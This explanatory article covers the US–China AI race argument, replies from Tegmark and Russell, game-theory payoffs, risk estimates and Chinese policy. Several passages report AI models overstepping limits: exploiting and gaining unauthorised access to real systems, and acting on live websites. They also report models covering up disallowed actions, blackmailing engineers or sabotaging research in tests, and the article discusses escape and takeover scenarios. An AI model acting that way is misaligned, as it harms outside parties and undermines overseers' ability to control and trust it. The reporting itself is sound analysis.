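# "Not an arms race but a suicide race": how Tegmark, Russell and other safety advocates answer the China argument

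## The race argument and the three replies

The race argument is a common objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that if the United States or its allies slowed down, China would take the lead and gain decisive power. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark wrote that "But China!" was the loudest objection he heard to a pause. Policy experts were still debating the point in September 2026, in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

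Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he co-founded in 2014. FLI works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. In March 2023 it published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", known as the pause letter. Stuart Russell, the other main critic of the race argument, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He has studied AI for more than 40 years, published one of the field's standard textbooks in 1995, and founded a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016.

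Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at those tasks. Tegmark expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, for a reason the mathematician I. J. Good gave in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Tegmark adds that people would gradually drop out of this loop, and that each round of improvement might then take weeks or hours instead of the years human researchers need.

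Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want, and keeping them matched as the system grows more capable. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system that acts against their interests.

### The argument as its holders make it

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. In it, he told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the same case in an essay against AI safety regulation, where he argued that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the United States and the West do not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both men,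 along with Wang's warning to a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the US on AI.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy to address this worry in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He imagines "powerful AI" compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade or so and, according to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence*, perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. Under his "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND, a coalition of democracies would scale up its AI quickly while denying rivals the most important chips. Once ahead, it would offer other countries a share of the benefits on its own terms. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian states would either convert to liberal democracy in exchange for the economic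 gains or face a superior military equipped with AI. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people in US and allied circles privately call the plan "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that it runs against America's own security interests.

The most detailed statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out two futures. In the first, the US and its allies close the loopholes in their chip export controls and stop Chinese labs from "distilling" American models (harvesting their outputs to copy their abilities). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, governments do not act, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

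Anthropic gives four reasons why the gap matters. Authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that limit on repression. A government that controls a new military capability could field it in weeks. Advanced AI also speeds up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in one field becomes a lead in many. Finally, the advantage compounds, because more computing power allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and the best models increasingly help to build their successors. One example in the paper is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

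The argument is strongest on safety. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead leaves room for caution. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. The model went along with 94% of plainly harmful requests, while American reference models did so for only 8%. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the US has a large lead.

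### Three premises

All these versions depend on the same three premises. The first is that the lead is decisive. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, members of the Biden administration adopted the idea that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance, a "decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic's version is more gradual. In its paper, Anthropic describes a continuing contest in which advantages accumulate, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

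The second premise is that China will not stop, so American restraint would change only who wins the race. Proponents point to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and to the tens of billions of dollars its government has since put into AI and semiconductors. China is also the only country besides the US with well-funded, highly skilled labs working at the frontier.

The third premise, that the winner keeps control, mostly goes unstated. A coalition can bargain with the benefits of powerful AI only if the AI does what the coalition wants. Likewise, a contest over which governments will shape the rules of an AI-enabled world presupposes that governments will still shape them. Amodei does not treat this as certain. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" and wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether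 our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield such power.

### The AGI "Manhattan Project" and the phrase "suicide race"

The race argument became a formal recommendation to Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during World War II.

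Tegmark answered in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (20 November 2024): "An AGI race is a suicide race." He argued that a system better than humans at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. In his view, nobody knows how to predict, control or reliably align such a system, and a race would leave no time to find out while giving each side every incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. He thought the likely result was an uncontrollable intelligence that might be running the systems that keep the country secure, including nuclear and financial ones.

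Tegmark called the contest a "hopium war", driven by the false hope that the winner could control AGI. He also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. He cited as evidence of the danger the 2023 warning about human extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. He proposed pursuing national security through "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals.

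The phrase was more than a year old by then. Tegmark had used it in his podcast interview with Lex Fridman (2023), *The Case for Halting AI Development*, released on 13 April 2023. He used it again twelve days later in an essay for TIME, where he wrote that the race to superintelligence looks like an arms race but "it's probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" In the same essay, he mocked the idea that a six-month pause would flip the outcome of the geopolitical race, and the idea that losing control to Chinese minds was scarier than losing it to digital minds that don't care about humans.

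The best-known wording comes from Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2024. A moderator asked Tegmark how America should respond to AI development with China in mind. "It's not an arms race between the US and China," he said, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024). He added that the first to reach AGI would lose control to a "future machine species", with ruinous results for everyone. This claim is stronger than the one in TIME because it drops the word "probably" and applies to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. At the same event he told Euronews that losing control of AGI "is just like walking right off a cliff", as Davies reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*.

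Russell also uses the image of a cliff. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) repeats a comment he gave the Financial Times in January 2025, in which he called the competition to build AGI "a race towards the edge of a cliff". He added that even the chief executives taking part had conceded a significant chance that whoever won would wipe out humanity along the way, since nobody knows how to control systems smarter than people. Russell was describing a serious risk, whereas Tegmark, by late 2024, was predicting an outcome. Russell made the comment amid the stir over DeepSeek, whose new model seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to DeepSeek by promising to bring forward some of his company's releases.

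Russell has since taken the message to a conference in Shanghai, which Yicai Global covered in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First* (2025). In a podcast with Daniel Faggella, *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, he compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. By September 2026, analysts were also warning that the US and China risked driving humanity "off a cliff", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026).

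### The three replies

Tegmark, Russell and FLI answer the race argument in three ways.

**Building AGI first gives a country no power if it then loses control of the system.** The race argument depends on the winner keeping control. If the winner loses it, whose laboratory built the system makes little difference. Tegmark concludes that once both governments see this, each has a selfish reason not to build AGI it can't control.

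**China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI too.** Advocates use this reply to challenge the premise that China will not stop. "They like their power," Tegmark said of the Chinese government at the Web Summit, and he asked why it would let a Chinese company build something that could take that power away. He expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies for their own reasons, as both already do with medicines and aircraft. These first steps require no treaty or trust between the two governments. Both would then worry about third countries such as North Korea, and would press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium on AGI until someone solves the control problem. Supporters can also cite Chinese statements. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) discusses one of them, a November 2026 warning in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*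 that AI could threaten human survival.

**The pause letter called for a halt by everyone, not by the West alone.** It sought a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This reply bears only indirectly on the premise that the lead is decisive. The advocates accept that a lead may be valuable, but deny that a short halt binding on everyone would give it away. They also think that unilateral restraint, in which one country or company slows down without any commitment from its rivals, would fail. "No player can pause alone," Tegmark wrote in 2023. Russell said in February 2026 that he believed the head of every major AI company wanted to disarm but could not do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief. Bove (2026) reported the remark in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the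 AI arms race*.

### The lobbying charge

Some critics also accuse AI companies of promoting the race story because it helped them avoid regulation and win government money. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives several examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

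The oldest example is from 2017. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The companies do not all want the same policy. Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Advocates' financial interest in the race argument is a reason to check its premises carefully, but it does not show that any of them is false.

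Similar suspicion now extends to companies' warnings about AI. After Anthropic issued one in September 2026, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urged readers to take it seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

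## Does anyone win if control is lost?

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against the entente strategy, is Tegmark's fullest case that nobody wins if control is lost. He posted it that October on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and debated it with readers in the comments.

Tegmark wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race "lose massively" as soon as one of them finishes. He expected the race to AGI to be a suicide race. If the West races, he argued, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will almost certainly cut corners on safety to get ahead. AGI will then arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.

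The argument depends heavily on AGI arriving before the control problem is solved, though Tegmark did not need to say when that would be. He noted that forecasts for AGI had moved closer over the previous decade, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. Most alignment work taught language models not to say bad things, which he compared to training a Nazi never to reveal his views. AI systems also increasingly combined language models with long-term memory, databases and software tools, and he considered research on controlling these hybrids extremely primitive.

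Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and other supporters of the entente strategy accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over. They differ from him only in predicting that they will keep control. He therefore challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish a plan for keeping control. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he would assume it was lying, because a company with a real plan would have reason to share it. Even if it lost the race, it would be better off if the winner's AGI was under control.

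A reader called Noosphere89 took up the challenge, proposing to train AI on large artificial datasets that show human values before it becomes capable enough to fool its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the plan had no proofs or even numerical limits on risk, which society already demands for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Noosphere89 doubted that formal proofs were feasible for AGI and thought several layers of imperfect safeguards could give enough confidence without them. Another reader, who had published a plan for aligning AI agents, agreed with most of the essay but called the contest "not clearly a suicide race". That reader expected the hope of controlled AGI to keep many people racing, and so thought policy had to allow for the possibility that they were right.

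### Tool AI

Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI instead. His examples include self-driving cars and the Nobel-winning AI that could transform medicine. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

Each country would set safety standards for AI, with stricter rules for more dangerous tools. Tegmark wanted the strictest rules to be numerical. A jet engine's risk of failure must stay below 0.0001% per hour of operation, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001% per year. A company could not sell AGI until it offered a comparable guarantee, just as it could not sell an unapproved drug. He would also apply the rules to development, as governments do for laboratory work that could start a pandemic. He thought good AGI would be worth the wait even if it took another couple of decades.

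Several readers objected that defining tool AI as AI we can control assumes the problem is already solved. One wrote that the definition "begs the question". It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because it works in a very narrow domain. But nobody knows how much risk to expect from a general assistant that manages someone's daily tasks, so the old disagreement returns. Another reader complained that most people would take "tool" to mean something like a hammer, while Tegmark's definition seemed to include an agent working independently, as long as someone could control it.

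Tegmark answered that companies would carry the burden of proof. Without a quantitative guarantee, a system would not count as tool AI and could not be sold. A third reader worried that a controllable assistant could still help someone build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that sensible standards would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants.

Tegmark's standard gives regulators a rule for cases where nobody can prove a system is safe, but it also makes the category of tool AI much smaller than his examples suggest. In 2024 a reader asked whether o1, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, would have to be banned. The question has become harder since. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems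 and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. A regulator who applied the standard strictly would probably have to withdraw many of the general-purpose agents now in use.

Enforcement could also become harder. One reader expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to make self-improving AI possible in small data centres within ten years, and eventually on home computers. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller machines, and the reader did not believe they would.

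### When racing pays

Russell compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a kind of comparison the AI researcher Katja Grace had questioned in a 2023 essay for TIME. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but each would lose by stopping alone. Either could at least hope to win. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player.

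Her analogy was a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint too and would be less careful. Whether sprinting makes sense depends partly on how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another runner joins.

Grace returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). Many people are racing to build AI, but that does not show that racing is in their interest. She compared them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

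A simple example with invented numbers shows when racing is in a country's interest. Suppose a country scores +10 if it wins the race and keeps control, and −10 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both countries score −100. If both hold back, each scores 0. Let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control, and assume that the countries are equally likely to win if both race.

If both countries race, the possible gain from winning and the possible loss from coming second cancel out, leaving each with −100*p*. A country that races alone gets 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. A country that holds back while its rival races gets −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*.

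| What happens | Payoff to our country | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only our country races | 10 − 110*p* | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −100*p* | −5 | −20 |
| Only the rival races | −10 − 90*p* | −14.5 | −28 |

When *p* is 5%, this is Russell's prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both held back. When *p* is 20%, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, because 0 is better than −12, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement. This change happens once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, because 10 − 110*p* is then negative.

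Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses the same structure. It puts the threshold at 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, the threshold would rise to 50%. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, who thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

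Restraint looks much less attractive if the rival is going to race anyway. When *p* is 20%, racing gives −20 and holding back gives −28. If joining the race doesn't change the risk of losing control, racing is the better choice at any value of *p* below 100%, because it at least offers a chance to win. But if the risk is 20% with one country racing, holding back becomes better once a second racer would push the risk above 28%. Tegmark's claim that competition makes both sides cut corners implies some increase, but he did not estimate how much.

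The argument therefore supports an agreement more strongly than it supports stopping alone. Tegmark went further when a reader called Akash asked whether he would ever support an entente strategy, for example if it became clear that China would not cooperate. He named no such circumstances and repeated that each country would abstain from AGI "out of national self-interest", with or without an agreement. In the example, his claim holds only if loss of control is nearly certain, or if a second racer makes it much more likely.

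Another reader pointed out that some leaders would accept a chance of losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over, and that a government could regulate consumer AI while secretly building AGI for its military. Trust therefore matters even in a stag hunt. If the risk of losing control is 20%, holding back is better only if a country thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will hold back too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise identifies verification and assurance as the hard part of any deal. Grace is more hopeful. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she questions the common belief that coordination is nearly impossible, and notes that four of the people apparently caught in the race describe AI as a huge, imminent risk.

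### Authoritarian rule and contained tests

Noosphere89 also argued that people might reasonably fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction. The commenter guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25% and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs would see a Chinese victory as a disaster even if it didn't lead to an AI catastrophe.

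In the example, if a rival's victory is worth −50 instead of −10, the 9% threshold for a stable agreement stays the same, because a rival that holds back cannot win. But holding back alone becomes much more dangerous. At a 20% risk, a country would need to be about 67% confident in its rival's restraint before holding back itself, up from 40%. If the rival raced, racing too would remain the better choice until it pushed the risk above 50%. People who fear authoritarian rule therefore have a strong reason to want verification and a weaker reason to reject a deal altogether.

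Tegmark replied that even someone who thought authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction would be "crazy" to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He expected both countries to build increasingly powerful tool AI instead, with mutually assured destruction deterring either from trying to conquer the other. This answers the objection only if both countries stop at tool AI, which the objector doubts. Noosphere89 considered Tegmark's evidence of Chinese concern fairly weak.

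Another reader noted that the two fears are connected. An AI-powered dictatorship can last only if somebody keeps control of the AI, so people who expect humans to lose control will consider permanent dictatorship less likely. Both camps could agree about what a government would do with AGI it controlled and still disagree about whether a government would ever control AGI. Other readers doubted that an American victory would protect democracy, since a president who controlled AGI might escape every check on presidential power.

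A different objection came from a reader who said some developers might not see the race as suicidal. They might think they could build AGI in a sealed laboratory, study it there, and release it only if they found a way to control it. The more dangerous AGI sounded, the more they would want to examine it before their enemies could. Only evidence that it could escape from the laboratory would change their minds. The reader feared that AGI would suddenly gain the ability to escape, and that the first escape might leave people no chance to respond.

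Recent events give some reason to doubt that developers will keep their tests isolated. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In October 2026 the company also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A properly isolated laboratory might still work, but companies have to isolate the system before it becomes dangerous, and pressure from rivals makes that harder.

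### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark argued that the safety community had split into two camps over racing. He described Camp A as people who want to "race to superintelligence safely". They consider superintelligence inevitable, often because of China, and want their own company or country to build it first. Camp B opposes the race because superintelligence could be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction. He thought Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tended to favour binding standards like those for medicines.

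Members of both camps had signed the 2023 warning about extinction. Tegmark wanted to show the difference between the camps with a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He offered it to the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies, and none signed.

Some readers welcomed the distinction. One said it ended a misleading alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it. Others thought the title encouraged people to take sides instead of discussing a specific disagreement, and a reply titled *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the framing "counterproductive". A reader who appeared to work at OpenAI objected to the statement itself, arguing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence means and that a prohibition would probably drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark answered that experts and legislators could settle the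 wording once there was political will for a ban.

One critical reader, whose position fits neither camp, wanted to try hard for global coordination while investing in safety in case it failed, and thought that "a relatively responsible developer shouldn't unilaterally stop". That is close to the best choice in the payoff example at a 20% risk, if the responsible developer's presence does not make the race much more dangerous.

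### How likely is loss of control?

Estimates of the risk became headline news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He considered current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence.

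All these figures are above the 9% threshold in the example, but the comparison is only rough. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean loss of control or the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, and there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from an alignment researcher sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has seen an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one.

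The estimates also leave out part of *p*. People could lose control of an AI without dying out, and a forecast for the next decade allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by then. Both suggest that the chance of losing control, if someone does build it, is higher than the extinction figure. On the other hand, some estimates include catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI they control.

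Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote as he joined its board that September that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ..." Christiano had long believed, according to Semafor, that the technology would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

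A small change in the estimated risk greatly changes how much a country needs to trust its rival. With the original payoffs, a country facing a 10% risk should hold back only if it is at least 90% confident that its rival will do the same. If the risk is 20%, the top of Hinton's range, 40% confidence is enough. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so two governments could look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree about how much trust a deal requires.

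Experiments on alignment training offer more concrete evidence, though only about existing models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

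The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations matched the largest set of direct examples on the original test with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over to new situations.

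These results partly support Tegmark's 2024 complaint that developers were training models to hide bad behaviour without changing the models' goals. Direct training made the models look safer on the test than they were elsewhere, but teaching them the reasons for good behaviour worked better than he might have expected. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier. Developers can use this to shape a model's values, but they cannot assume that the final stage of training alone determines them.

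Anthropic was still cautious in December, when Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking the results is also getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Developers may therefore have less warning when a more capable system has failed to learn what they tried to teach it.

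## Do China's leaders fear losing control of AI?

A deal to hold back is much easier to reach if China has its own reasons to want one. Tegmark thinks it does, because its leaders "like their power". During the debate over *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, he also said that Chinese leaders seemed more concerned about extinction than Western ones, but Noosphere89 found his evidence for this weak.

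Russell's argument depends less on what Chinese leaders feel, because two players can escape a prisoner's dilemma as long as both prefer mutual restraint to a race, whatever their reasons. Russell has also worked on the problem with Chinese scientists. In March 2024 he signed a joint statement in Beijing with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The statement set out "red lines" for AI, including a rule that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In July 2025 Yao and Hinton backed a similar appeal in Shanghai for red lines that governments could verify.

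Leading Chinese scientists clearly share the fear of losing control of AI. It is harder to tell whether the Party leadership does. The evidence comes from its speeches and rules, the conduct of Chinese laboratories, and the commitments Beijing will accept.

### What leaders and their advisers say

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. In the same speech he called for an "independent and controllable" base of AI hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments could not cut off. The word "controllable" is therefore weak evidence on its own that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, because Chinese officials use it both for technology that obeys its operators and for technology that does not depend on American suppliers.

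Statements from 2026 are more specific. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several from around Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of the technology's rapid progress. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, listed loss of control over AI agents among the dangers China and the US should assess together.

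These experts help shape the debate inside China, but they do not speak for the government. The November warning in *Qiushi* about human survival carries more authority because the Party publishes the journal. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern to Americans about whether the US regulates its most advanced models enough. Tegmark's theory would predict this concern, because the strongest models are American and a Chinese leader who feared uncontrollable AI would worry first about American laboratories. But a rival could also find it useful to voice this concern whether or not it feared losing control of AI.

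The same experts attach conditions to cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment rules that the US had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

### What the rules require and what laboratories do

China's rules contain one of the most explicit official descriptions of an AI takeover anywhere. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

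The framework is guidance, however, so its warning about self-replication carries no penalties and sets developers no legal limit. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding, but they mainly concern political content. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A developer can therefore face immediate legal trouble if its chatbot criticises the Party.

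Chinese laboratories' record does not suggest strong pressure from China's leaders to prepare for loss of control. Most of the leading laboratories had published no safety evaluation results by 2025, and FLI's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, put all three Chinese companies it assessed in winter 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) in the D range. Low grades are not unique to Chinese companies, since Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also scored in the D range. There are also exceptions within China. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, including loss of control.

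The policy of releasing models openly is more revealing. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) of many of their best models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall or switch off every copy. State media present open release as a national strength. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) says that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that other developers have built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A government can support open release and still fear uncontrollable AI if it thinks today's models are too weak to be dangerous. It would then have to stop the releases at some point, and Beijing has not said publicly when.

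### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow AI development, and Musk and Altman agreed. Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten US national security. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI.

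Guo was responding to a claim about the danger from China and did not say whether AI could escape human control. Critics could easily mistake his answer for a dismissal of the danger from AI.

The Global Times investigation followed on 18 September. The Party-controlled newspaper accused the American executives of using safety to protect their market position. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. One analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into a lasting barrier. Another, Liang Huaixin, saw an attempt to preserve American "technological hegemony", because Amodei wanted to keep chip export controls while bringing China under similar limits on the pace of development.

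Many American critics of the slowdown made the same charge of self-interest, and the newspaper quoted one of them, the former White House official David Sacks. The newspaper accepted that there were "legitimate safety concerns around AI" that required global discussion, but it objected to who would set the limits and who would benefit from them.

Meanwhile, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent held a dialogue on AI during a round of economic talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* calls it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September in a briefing that was mostly about tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

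On the same day, Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read the contrast as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries and Trump was not. But Xi risked little by taking this position, because while Trump was publicly resisting limits, nobody was going to ask Xi that week which limits China would accept.

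CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit ended without major breakthroughs, but both governments confirmed a new channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with another round by November.

### One agreement, two accounts

The governments used different terms for AI when describing the deal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout its announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

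| | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
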